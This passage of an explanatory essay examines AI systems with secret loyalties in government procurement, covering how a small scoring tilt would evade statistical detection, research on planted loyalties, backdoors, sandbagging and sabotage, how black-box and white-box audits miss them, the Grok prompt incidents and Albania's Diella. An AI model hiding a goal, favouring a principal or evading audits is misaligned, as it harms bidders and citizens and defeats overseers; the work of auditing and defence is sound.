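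For now, this evidence gives a ministry reason to be careful about where its training text comes from, but it doesn't show that a strategic loyalty could spread the same way.

### Forty extra contracts

A hidden objective, unlike correlated errors, shifts the average outcome in someone's favour. Suppose a large firm enters 2,000 tenders a year and would win 25% of them, or 500, if the scoring were fair. If the model raises the firm's success rate by 2 percentage points, the firm wins 540 contracts a year, 40 more than it would under fair scoring.

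The model could do this without choosing a bad bid. Suppose 160 of the 2,000 tenders are near-ties between this firm and one other. The firm should win about 80 of them. If it wins 120, it has its 40 extra contracts, and an official can defend every award because both bids were good.

No single office would notice much either. If 50 offices each ran 40 of the tenders, the firm could expect ten wins in each office under fair scoring, and the tilt would add less than one a year. Only someone who combined the records from all 50 offices would have a chance of seeing it.

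Even then, luck could explain a single year. Under fair scoring, the number of wins has a standard deviation of about 19, and a firm would win 540 or more in roughly one year in 50. Among 50 honest firms of this size, about one would do as well by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the tilt, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, an auditor needs about this many tenders:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 0.02² = 3,675

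In the sample-size calculation, 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms, 0.84 sets the chance of detection, 0.25 times 0.75 is the variance of a single result, and 0.02 is the size of the tilt. At 2,000 tenders a year, collecting enough results would take nearly two years, by which time the firm would have gained about 74 contracts.

A smaller tilt would win the firm more extra contracts before anyone found it. Because the formula squares the tilt, halving it to 1 percentage point quadruples the number of tenders needed to detect it, to 14,700. That is more than seven years of records, and the firm would win about 147 extra contracts over that time.

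All this assumes that the auditor knows the fair rate is 25%, but in practice nobody would. She could compare the firm's results before and after the model arrived, but she would then need about twice as many tenders from each period, and the firm might have improved in the meantime. It would be far better to look only at the near-ties, where 120 wins instead of 80 would be more than six standard deviations from the fair result. To do that, she needs a way to identify close competitions without relying on the model's own scores.

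Now suppose the firm bribes an official who handles ten of its tenders a year. It would normally win two or three of them. If he awards it all ten, it gains 7.5 contracts on average, but the chance of that happening honestly is about one in a million. If he tilts his decisions by only 2 percentage points, he is almost impossible to catch, but the firm gains only one extra contract every five years. To get 40 extra contracts a year this way, it would have to bribe 200 officials and rely on all of them to keep quiet.

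A model can also influence decisions it doesn't make. Dillingham and colleagues point out that a model listing policy options for an official has to put one of them first, and that a first draft can steer an official who later revises it heavily. A firm might benefit more from a model that helped write the tender than from one that scored the bids. This influence would be harder to measure, because there would be no win rate to compare with a fair one.

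### Has this happened to a government?

As far as public records show, nobody has found an AI system with a secret loyalty steering a state's decisions. A well-hidden loyalty would leave little public evidence, but that is true of any model, so it isn't grounds for accusing one. A more useful question is which steps of such an attack people have carried out.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained narrow loyalties into small open models, which then favoured a chosen principal under particular conditions. Banerjee and Aarne report that an outsider has also contaminated a widely used product. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safety limits. Weakening safety limits is a much simpler change than teaching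 a model to favour a firm in close competitions.

The idea that a model could hold a broad loyalty and choose for itself when and how to act on it is still an extrapolation. Banerjee argues that such a loyalty could cause catastrophic harm only if a model learned it as intended, could hide it from the people overseeing the model, and had the ability and the position to act on it. He thinks attackers can already instil such a loyalty, or nearly so. Of these conditions, he is least certain that a model could hide the loyalty. He expects models to become able enough to act on it once they can automate AI research. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) also says that these attacks could be truly catastrophic only with AI much more capable than the systems of January 2026. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the awareness and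 independence to scheme for an attacker, though they thought this might change soon. These are forecasts by people who study the threat, and they need frequent checking because AI is improving quickly.

The tender example requires much less, since the model only has to favour one firm slightly. The experiment by Graf and colleagues is the nearest evidence, but it measured the probability that models assigned to certain sentences, and most of the preference faded with later training. The tilt of 2 percentage points is an assumption for the arithmetic. To test whether it is realistic, researchers would have to plant a preference in a current commercial model, put the model through the usual later training and have it score realistic bids.

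An accidental bias is more plausible, because it doesn't require an attacker to get past filters, insiders or later training. A model trained on 20 years of contract awards could learn to favor the firm with the asphalt plant and give it the same 40 extra contracts, and the firm might never know why it won them.

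## Could anyone find a hidden objective?

At 2,000 tenders a year, an auditor who sees only the results would need nearly two years to detect a small tilt towards one firm. If she can examine the model itself, she might find the tilt before the government signs a contract. How much she can learn depends on what the developer and the government let her see.

### What an auditor can inspect

| Evidence | What it might show | Who usually holds it |
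|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How the model responds to questions and invented cases | Anyone who can use the model |
| Weights and internal activity | Traces of a goal that the answers don't reveal | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Training data | Planted or lopsided examples | The developer |
| Records of real decisions | Who gained over thousands of cases | The offices that run the model |

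A black-box audit uses only a model's inputs and outputs. The auditor asks the model about its goals, gives it invented cases, or writes the start of an answer and lets the model continue. Banerjee and Aarne think such tests are unlikely to uncover even a basic backdoor. They want developers to run black-box and white-box tests automatically at every stage of training.

A white-box audit also covers the weights and the internal activity, meaning the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. An auditor can train a probe, a simple program that learns to tell the activity behind true statements from the activity behind false ones, or have a second model describe the activity in plain language. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), such a model detected that researchers had trained another model on risky financial advice. It did so by comparing that model's activity on a harmless prompt before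 and after that training.

Records of real decisions are the only direct evidence of what a model did in office, and an auditor can use them to run the same cases again. In the tender office, she could swap the names on two closely matched bids and see whether the winner changes. If the model awards one firm three out of four near-ties, a few dozen reruns should reveal the bias. But this test would miss a backdoor triggered by a phrase in the firm's bid, because the phrase would stay in the text when the names were swapped. The bid would win under either name and appear to be the better one. The experiments below all examine models in a laboratory, so they give little idea of how well an audit of a ministry's files would work.

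### Three teams out of four

In 2025 Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, and his colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to uncover it. The goal was to give answers that reward models overrate. Reward models are programs that often score another model's answers during training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the goal. According to Dillingham and colleagues, the successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data. The team that failed could only query the model, which is all most outside auditors can do.

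The exercise showed that people can find a hidden goal they knew nothing about in advance. The successful teams could see both the weights and the data, so the exercise can't show which mattered more. One team's failure is also weak evidence against black-box audits, but a later experiment tested such audits much more thoroughly, on models loyal to a particular person.

### Questioning a loyal model

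In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger used three models, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights. In narrow circumstances, each encouraged users to take extreme action in favour of a particular politician. The models did this in about 70% of the test conversations that met those circumstances.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty with five static techniques, which use prompts written in advance. They included direct questions and half-written answers for the model to complete. The researchers collected 30 answers for each technique and model, or 450 in all, at each of several levels of knowledge:

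| Level | What the auditor knows | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
| 2 | Models can also be secretly loyal to someone | 0 of 450 |
| 3 | The circumstances in which this loyalty appears, but not whom it serves | 0 of 450 |
| 4 | Whom it serves, but not the circumstances | 21 of 450 |
| 5 | Both | About 18% for the 7-billion-weight model |

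The best result at level 4 came from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly, which worked in 5 of 30 attempts. At level 5, the auditor already knows everything she was looking for and is only confirming it.

An automated auditing agent, which adapts its questions as a conversation develops, did little better. At the first three levels it couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from unaltered ones. At level 5 it drew out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations, but the unaltered version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. Extreme prompts can get alarming answers even from an unaltered model, so an auditor needs an unaltered copy of the model being tested for comparison.

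These were small models, and 30 answers can easily miss a behaviour that occurs 5% of the time. The behaviour was also so narrow that it appeared less often with the auditing agent than in the test conversations, so some audits may have contained little evidence of it. A model that acted on its loyalty more often would be more useful to its principal, but it would also give auditors more chances to observe the behaviour.

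### Checking the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They mixed contaminated examples into ordinary conversations at three concentrations, took 100 random examples from each mixture and had another AI model rate how worrying each one looked, from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was contaminated, 5 of the 7 examples with the top rating were contaminated. At 6.25%, 3 of 5 were, and at 3.125%, 1 of 3 was. Lamerton and Roger point out that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation.

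The first sample would have contained about 12 contaminated examples, and the check still missed more than half of them. It also gave the top rating to two clean examples in every sample, a false alarm rate of about 2%. That is manageable for 100 conversations, but Souly and colleagues planted their backdoor using contaminated documents that made up only one part in roughly 600,000 of the training text. At that concentration, a 2% false alarm rate would produce about 12,000 false alarms for every contaminated document, even if the check caught all the contaminated ones.

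A developer would therefore do better to check the smaller datasets used in later training, where an attacker's examples would probably make up a larger share. Even there, the experiments on owls and the United Kingdom suggest that data can pass on a preference even when no single example looks suspicious. In the conference summary of their work, Lamerton and Roger conclude that auditors probably need data checks and white-box methods as well as black-box tests.

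### Does looking inside help?

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models to compare auditing methods. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had learned not to admit it. An automated investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. Using only ordinary conversation, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

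The best tool raised the success rate to 58%. It was a black-box tool that used another model to write many different openings for the audited model to complete. White-box tools helped on the easiest group of models, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made results slightly worse on models with stronger training against admitting anything. One white-box tool, meant to make models more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. The models began admitting to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them.

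This seems to contradict the 2025 exercise, where the teams with the weights won. But those teams were people, whereas the investigator here was an AI model that often misread the evidence or ignored useful tools. The teams could also search the training data, which the investigator had no tool for searching. The data may have helped the 2025 teams more than the weights did.

More recent white-box work trains a model to describe itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of models with known behaviours and trained one small addition to the weights that made each model report its own behaviour. When they attached it to the AuditBench models, which it had not been trained on, the investigator succeeded on 59% of attempts. This is well above the 44% they report for the best earlier white-box tool, but almost the same as the 58% Sheshadri and colleagues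 got with a black-box tool.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the method on a replica of the model from the 2025 exercise. It revealed 16 of the model's 52 habits, compared with two from questioning alone, but never the goal that connected them. An auditor in the tender office might learn that the model prefers long bids and certain phrases without learning that this is how one firm writes its bids. The method also often reports behaviours that a model doesn't have, so its reports are leads to follow up with other tests. A ministry that treated them as proof would repeat the Post Office's mistake with Horizon.

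Progress since then has been gradual. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) averaged the weights of existing models to create more material for this kind of training. The AuditBench models then correctly described their hidden behaviour 4.7 percentage points more often.

Another approach is to question a weaker copy. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained copies on the answers that 14 of the AuditBench models gave to everyday questions. They hoped that each copy would pick up the hidden behaviour faster than the habit of concealing it. When asked directly, the original models revealed the behaviour in 22% of answers, and the copies revealed it in up to 65%. From three random answers, a second AI model could name at least the topic of the behaviour 78% of the time for the copies and 38% of the time for the originals.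 Copies of a model with no hidden behaviour rarely made false admissions, except for two behaviours that many models claim under pressure.

The advantage largely disappeared when the copy started from different pretrained weights, so this method mostly suits the developer, who has the original ones. Prasanna and colleagues chose models that seemed able to describe their own behaviour. A model with a backdoor may not be able to do this, in which case its copy would reveal nothing.

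### False alarms

Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't penalise an auditor who suspects every model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models without one. A team examined five models, two of which concealed their abilities in tests. The team judged only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three that concealed nothing. With more powerful methods, it got two right, still worse than tossing a coin. Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped run the game, reports that white-box methods were much more promising than black-box ones, but that false alarms undermined the team's confidence in the white-box methods.

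*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit at Anthropic that went better. Researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two innocent ones. A researcher using an automated auditing agent identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and scores pointed to only one of the saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two but lost it when summarising thousands of conversations. The researcher found this evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations himself.

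These saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and Anthropic was auditing its own models with people who knew its systems well. A ministry would have neither advantage. The lesson about averages still applies, because a hidden objective that matters in a few important tenders could disappear from an overall score.

False alarms are particularly harmful in a country with one system. If the only model fails an audit, the government has to either stop making decisions or continue with a model it suspects. Ministers who can't govern without the model have a strong reason to dismiss the finding, even when it is right.

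### Five advantages for defenders

Despite these results, Banerjee argues that a planted loyalty should be easier to defend against than a harmful goal that emerges by accident in training. He gives five reasons, some of which depend on a country having more than one system.

Defenders who know how someone could plant a loyalty may be able to plant one in a test model and study the traces it leaves. The attacker also needs some way to check that the loyalty has taken hold, and defenders might discover the same check. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, meaning he thinks it possible but not necessarily likely. The approach could still work in a country with one system, provided the defenders have as much skill and computing power as the attacker. A ministry that rents a foreign company's model probably lacks both, as well as the weights to experiment on.

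Defenders may also be able to monitor the people who could plant a hidden objective, rather than the AI itself. Banerjee expects attackers to use automated AI researchers for the technical work, so someone would have to type instructions in fairly plain language. Reading those messages is easier than working out what a very capable model is doing. This wouldn't reveal a preference that arose by accident, because nobody would have typed instructions for it. The messages would also be in the developer's logs, and an attacker who runs the company may decide who reads them. With one national system, the whole government relies on one company to monitor its own staff and managers.

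Different companies' models are also unlikely to have the same loyalties. Someone who plants one at OpenAI probably hasn't managed it at Google and Anthropic too, so a government can give all three companies' models the same task and investigate when they disagree. A country with one system gives up this advantage more completely than any other. It could keep a second model just for audits, but comparing the two would miss any preference both had learned from the same past awards. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the rest, which would leave no equally capable model to check its model against.

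Banerjee's fourth reason is that defenders need to catch each attacker only once. A researcher caught planting a loyalty can go to prison and never work at an AI company again. Banerjee accepts that this threat works less well against foreign states. It also works badly if the loyalty serves the country's own leader, because prosecutors may answer to him. Where one model makes every important decision, an attacker may also need to succeed only once.

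Finally, the list of people an AI system might secretly serve is short enough for an auditor to test its loyalty to each one in turn. Banerjee counts about 25 people who should have high priority in these tests, such as heads of hostile states, senior officials at home and the chief executives of AI companies. Adding everyone with access to training systems brings the total to between 500 and 2,000.

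Lamerton and Roger's results only partly support this. Knowing the principal's name helped, but most attempts still failed because the auditor didn't know when the loyalty would appear. Suppose she tries 100 possible circumstances for each of 25 suspects and runs 20 automated conversations for each combination. That makes 50,000 conversations. A national system would need a longer list of suspects, since a model that scores tenders could favour any bidder, and 2,000 suspects would bring the total to 4 million. Using a single system does help, because the government has only one model to test.

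### Who checks for loyalty to the government?

In the United States, the public bodies best placed to run such tests include the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. Both belong to the executive branch. Dillingham and colleagues argue that these agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to a developer or a foreign state, but no reason to look for loyalty to the executive itself.

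The executive can also put pressure on the companies that would have to plant such a loyalty. It awards contracts, controls export licences for AI chips and can bring antitrust cases. Dillingham and colleagues think a company that expects favours in return could bias its model without being asked. They compare this to the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. An appeals court called that pressure unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

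Some people in the executive have an incentive to look for a hidden objective. Career officials may refuse to cover for a minister, and a new president would be glad to find a model loyal to their predecessor. Anthropic's dispute with the White House also shows that a company may resist pressure even when doing so causes it considerable harm. But an official who suspects the president's own model has to report it to people the president appointed, and the evidence may come out too late to affect an election.

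Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team. It could join an existing congressional agency or a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. The team would have legal authority to test the models that government offices use, including ordinary commercial ones, and would report to Congress and, where possible, the public. They suggest that independent researchers audit the commercial models until the team exists. If such audits became normal, a government that later shut the auditors out would attract attention.

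They also expect some companies to welcome this. A company under pressure to plant a loyalty could reply that auditors would find it. With current methods, that would be a bluff, since the best tools in AuditBench missed about 40% of hidden behaviours even with ten guesses at each. Independent researchers could mostly only query the models, the kind of access that failed in 2025. They could still find an open bias, and the congressional team could build on their work.

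One objection to the proposal is the need for secrecy. Developers guard their weights because a thief could copy the whole model, and some government models run on classified systems. The evaluator's staff could get security clearances and work on the developer's premises, so that the weights never leave the building. They could publish their conclusions but keep the exact tests private, since an attacker who knew the tests could train a model to pass them. The public would then have to trust findings it couldn't check.

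Competence may be harder to secure. Few people can do this work, and AI companies pay them far more than Congress does. More automated tools won't fully solve this, because they can miss things too. In the Anthropic audit, the agent overlooked evidence it had collected itself. The evaluator could hire outside teams for particular audits, but many of the best candidates will have worked for the companies they examine. The evaluator should also avoid using a model to audit itself.

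Partisan control is another problem. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by withdrawing its funding after a new majority took over, and it could do the same to a successor. When the president's party controls Congress, its leaders may be no more willing than he is to test the system for loyalty to him. A long fixed term for the evaluator's head would help, like the 15-year term of the head of the Government Accountability Office. The law could also let the minority party order tests.

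The problem is worse in a parliamentary system, where the government usually controls the majority. An evaluator there could report to a committee chaired by a member of the opposition, like the one that examines public spending in Britain's House of Commons. In any country, the law would need to guarantee the evaluator access to the weights, the training data and the records of real decisions. An evaluator who could only use the system through the developer's website would be in the same position as the team that failed in 2025.

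## Who could capture the system?

If an audit found that the tender office's model favoured one road builder, investigators would ask who could have changed the model, its instructions or the information it received. Some of those people work for the government, others work for the company that trained the model, and a few may have no official connection with either.

### Who can change what

How many people a change takes depends on each organisation's rules, so the numbers here are rough.

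| Who | What they can change | How many people it takes | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data suppliers | Text that the model learns from, but not what it learns | One, if the text gets past the developer's filters | The text itself, if the developer keeps its training data |
| Developer's staff | Training data, training code and weights, for every office | One with broad access, or more if colleagues must approve changes | Access logs and training records, held by the developer |
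| Developer's executives | The model's intended behaviour, and the rules for approving changes | A few engineers to carry out the order, or fewer if AI does the work | Messages and records that the executives may be able to withhold |
| Operator | One office's system prompt and data | One person with editing rights, unless someone else must approve | Earlier versions of the prompt, if the office keeps them |
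| Platform administrator | Which models every office can reach, and any settings they share | One or two | A platform log, which the administrator may be able to edit |
| Ministers | Orders, budgets, appointments and contracts | At least one official or supplier who complies | A written order, or nothing if the minister gives it by phone |
| Outside intruders | Whatever the account they break into can change | No insiders, if a stolen password is enough | Login and network records, unless the intruders erase them |

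Someone who plants text on the web might affect the system's decisions in every office, but the effect is hard to predict. An official who edits the system's prompt in the tender office affects only that office, but can name the firm that should win. An engineer at the developer may be able to affect every office and also control the result precisely, so the government should know how many colleagues have to approve her work.

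Needing more people makes a plan harder to keep secret. Suppose everyone who has to take part has the same chance, q, of reporting the plan, whatever the others do. If the plan needs k people, then:

chance that nobody reports it = (1 − q)ᵏ

If each person involved has a 10% chance of exposing a plan, one that needs a single engineer stays secret 90% of the time, and one that needs ten people stays secret 35% of the time. If a firm had to bribe 200 officials to win its 40 extra contracts, the chance of keeping the plan secret would be less than one in a billion. These figures overstate the risk of exposure for large plans, because a minister would approach people he expected to agree. A rule requiring someone else to approve each change therefore works best when the person making the change can't choose who approves it.

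A minister could capture the system without any technical skill. If he wanted extra documents from claimants in opposition districts, he would only have to find an official willing to edit the prompt. The log would show the official's name, the new line and perhaps a respectable reason, such as preventing fraud. Governments are entitled to change how they check claims, so the edit alone wouldn't show whether the minister was fighting fraud or punishing voters. To establish his purpose, investigators would need a witness, or figures showing that fraud was no more common in those districts than elsewhere.

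Most of these traces also belong to the organisation under suspicion. Sending a copy of every change straight to the national audit office would help, provided the minister can't give the audit office orders.

An intruder might do damage without altering the system. If a firm stole the tender office's prompt and could buy the same commercial model, it could score hundreds of drafts of its bid in private and submit the one that scored highest. The office's model would be working normally, so testing it for a hidden objective would reveal nothing.

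### An unauthorised line in Grok's instructions

Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions from users of X, his social network. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often claimed that white farmers there faced persecution.

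xAI said the next day that someone had changed the system prompt of the Grok bot on X without authorisation, at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time. The new line told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI had a review process for such changes, but the person had bypassed it. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

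It was the second such episode in three months. In February, users had found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without asking anyone, and the company removed it.

The May episode shows that one edit could change what Grok told people across a whole social network, and that xAI's review rule did not stop it. Somebody wrote the line, so the change was deliberate, but xAI did not name the person or explain the motive. The public evidence could fit an employee who was trying to please Musk, trying to embarrass him or following an order. xAI investigated itself, and outsiders couldn't see the access logs that might have settled the question.

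Users noticed the change within hours because it was clumsy and made the model give strange answers about South Africa. A line in the tender office's prompt telling the model to prefer "proven regional experience" in close competitions would look sensible, and bidders would see nothing strange in the answers they received.

### Why did Grok 4 look up its owner's opinions?

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Users soon noticed that when they asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. They could see this because Grok displayed its searches and a version of its reasoning.

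The programmer Simon Willison repeated the test and got the same result. He found nothing in the system prompt that told Grok to consult Musk. His best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, so it looked for Musk's opinion when asked for its own. Grok responded differently when Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support. It ran several searches and wrote a long comparison.

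xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. It said the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI changed the system prompt to tell Grok that its answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that researchers should study such loyalties, and cites a deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views. The Grok episode shows that a widely used model can defer to its owner without an instruction in its prompt to do so, but not that anyone at xAI wanted this. An accident is plausible, and an engineer who wanted a secret loyalty would be unlikely to let the model display its searches for Musk's posts. But the prompt isn't enough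 to rule out a deliberate choice in training. Only xAI's training records could do that, and xAI has not opened them to outside investigators.

The correction may also not have covered every use of the model, because it added a line to the system prompt and left the weights unchanged. A government office that ran the same model with its own prompt might have needed to add the line itself. In the same month, xAI won one of the Pentagon's four AI contracts. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon's version looked up Musk's opinions, but an office that buys a model should test it with the office's own instructions. If the developer hides the model's reasoning, the office would see only the answers.

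### Albania appoints Diella

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for public services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would take charge of public procurement. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that he promised tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Diella's avatar, in traditional dress, addressed parliament on 18 September while opposition members protested.

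Rama argued that Albania is "a country of cousins", where everyone knows someone, and that technology has no friends and does not fear reprisals. He also said the government was delegating only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* reports that the opposition asked whom the police would arrest if the AI minister made a mistake or helped a fraud, and suggested it would be the programmer.

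The people who run an AI system have relatives they could favor, even though the system itself has none. The decrees appointing Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama and his cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and operating the virtual minister, Diella. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and manages it, according to El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Tirana Times describes AKSHI as an office under the prime minister's authority. Rama therefore had authority over both the system and the agency that maintained it.

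DW found that, a month after the appointment, the government had still given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. Kayser-Bril warned that officials could favour bidders by altering the code or contaminating the training data, and that neither would leave a trace. Good logs kept by someone independent could still reveal such tampering. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but by August 2026 it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

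### The investigation into AKSHI

In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court placed AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect them of helping a criminal group rig the agency's tenders. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* sets out the accusations against the two and six others. Officials allegedly used unlawful criteria to favour certain companies, while businessmen allegedly threatened competitors to make them drop their appeals. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 for this purpose. They have seized assets worth about €40 million.

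No court has convicted any of the accused. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged several of them but indicted nobody, and the tenders under suspicion did not include Diella's development, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). In September 2026, a year after the appointment, El País (Uruguay) reported no sign that anyone had used Diella itself for wrongdoing. In November Karçanaj, by then the agency's former director, was still reporting to prosecutors under a court order.

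The case is therefore not evidence that anyone captured Diella. But if the accusations are true, even a scoring model that nobody had tampered with would have helped little. It would have applied the unlawful criteria correctly and given the favoured company the highest score, and it couldn't have protected a competitor from threats. A corrupt official might still prefer to control the model, because changing a prompt might need only one person. The alleged scheme needed at least eight, and it left bank accounts, villas and frightened witnesses for prosecutors to find.

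### What does Diella do in tenders?

In September 2026, after almost a year, Diella's role in tenders was still unclear, according to the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network. The head of Albania's procurement agency told the network's reporters that the project was still in development. Officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications.

In November, Rama announced a larger plan, under which a central purchasing body will buy for the ministries and Diella will collect bidders' documents from more than 40 public registers. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the system will also oversee how officials write specifications, set price limits and evaluate bids. Rama said that people would still make the decisions and that the government was ready to start building. Kokonozi (2026) reports in *Prokurimet publike me asistent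 të ri virtual* that a second procurement assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella.

Diella was still used mainly on the e-Albania website. A version launched that autumn lets people ask for a service in ordinary language, then opens the right form and helps prepare the document. It handles about 20,000 interactions a day, according to 24-ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

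Collecting documents from registers could reduce corruption, because an official couldn't disqualify an unwelcome bidder over a missing certificate. But under the plan, one system would oversee several stages that could otherwise check one another. Someone who controlled it could tailor the specification to a particular firm, set a price limit that suited it and then give its bid the highest score. An independent evaluator might notice that only one company could meet the specification, but an evaluator who relied on Diella might not.

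Rama's own figures suggest that Albania could make progress without an AI minister. He said contracts negotiated directly, without competition, fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year, when Diella was still helping people use a website. But these figures don't measure rigging within competitive tenders, which prosecutors suspect at AKSHI.

### Who answers for its decisions?

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mention the virtual minister. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister duties that neither the constitution nor any law provides for.

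The court rejected the claim on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It held that the decrees concerned one person, the prime minister, and set no general rule that the court could review. It also held that a fifth of the members of parliament could not bring a dispute about the division of powers unless a power of their own was at stake. It therefore did not decide whether presenting Diella as a minister was constitutional.

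The court still described Diella as a tool with no legal personality and said the decrees did not make it a member of the cabinet. It also said that using technology can't create, extend or transfer a public power, so the official who holds the power remains responsible for whatever he does through an AI system. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* adds that the court called for a clear legal framework, human oversight and a way to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data.

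Two judges dissented, according to 24-ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”*. They thought the court should have decided the main question, because a minister has to be a person who can bear political and legal responsibility. They also thought that calling Diella a minister conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised, so it was more than a matter of image.

The majority's answer is clear enough for courts to apply, but it may hold one person responsible for a decision that someone else controls. Suppose somebody at AKSHI alters Diella's instructions, and as a result it ranks a road builder first. The official who signs the contract is responsible for the award, though he may have no right to read the instructions and no way to tell that they have changed. The person who altered them could be prosecuted, but only if someone finds the alteration. It would be much fairer to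 the official if the law let him see the instructions and every change to them before he signed.

### Pressure on a supplier

Albania's government controls AKSHI, but like most governments, it doesn't own the companies that train the models it uses. A government can still pressure a supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in 2026.

The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to lift its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline.

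The government went much further than ending a contract. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

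The Pentagon says the armed forces can't depend on a supplier that limits lawful operations. It feared that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during one. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for the two purposes in dispute. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described Anthropic's restrictions more broadly in November. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) records him telling CNBC that they also ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, which make up much of defence contractors' work.

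Anthropic argues the government is punishing it for its views on AI safety, and that the same could happen to any contractor whose opinions the government dislikes. It also says the law behind one of the orders was meant for hostile foreign companies. It estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

The two courts that ruled on the supply-chain orders applied different laws. In August, a California judge blocked one order. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly, and she called the record justifying its actions "slim". In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other order by two votes to one. It found that the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public statements. The dissenting judge thought the law behind this order, too, required malicious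 intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The appeals court's reasoning applies to any government that buys a model. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges were right that a developer's influence remains in the weights, but this is true of every developer, so it can't by itself distinguish a dangerous supplier from a safe one. The court also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation.

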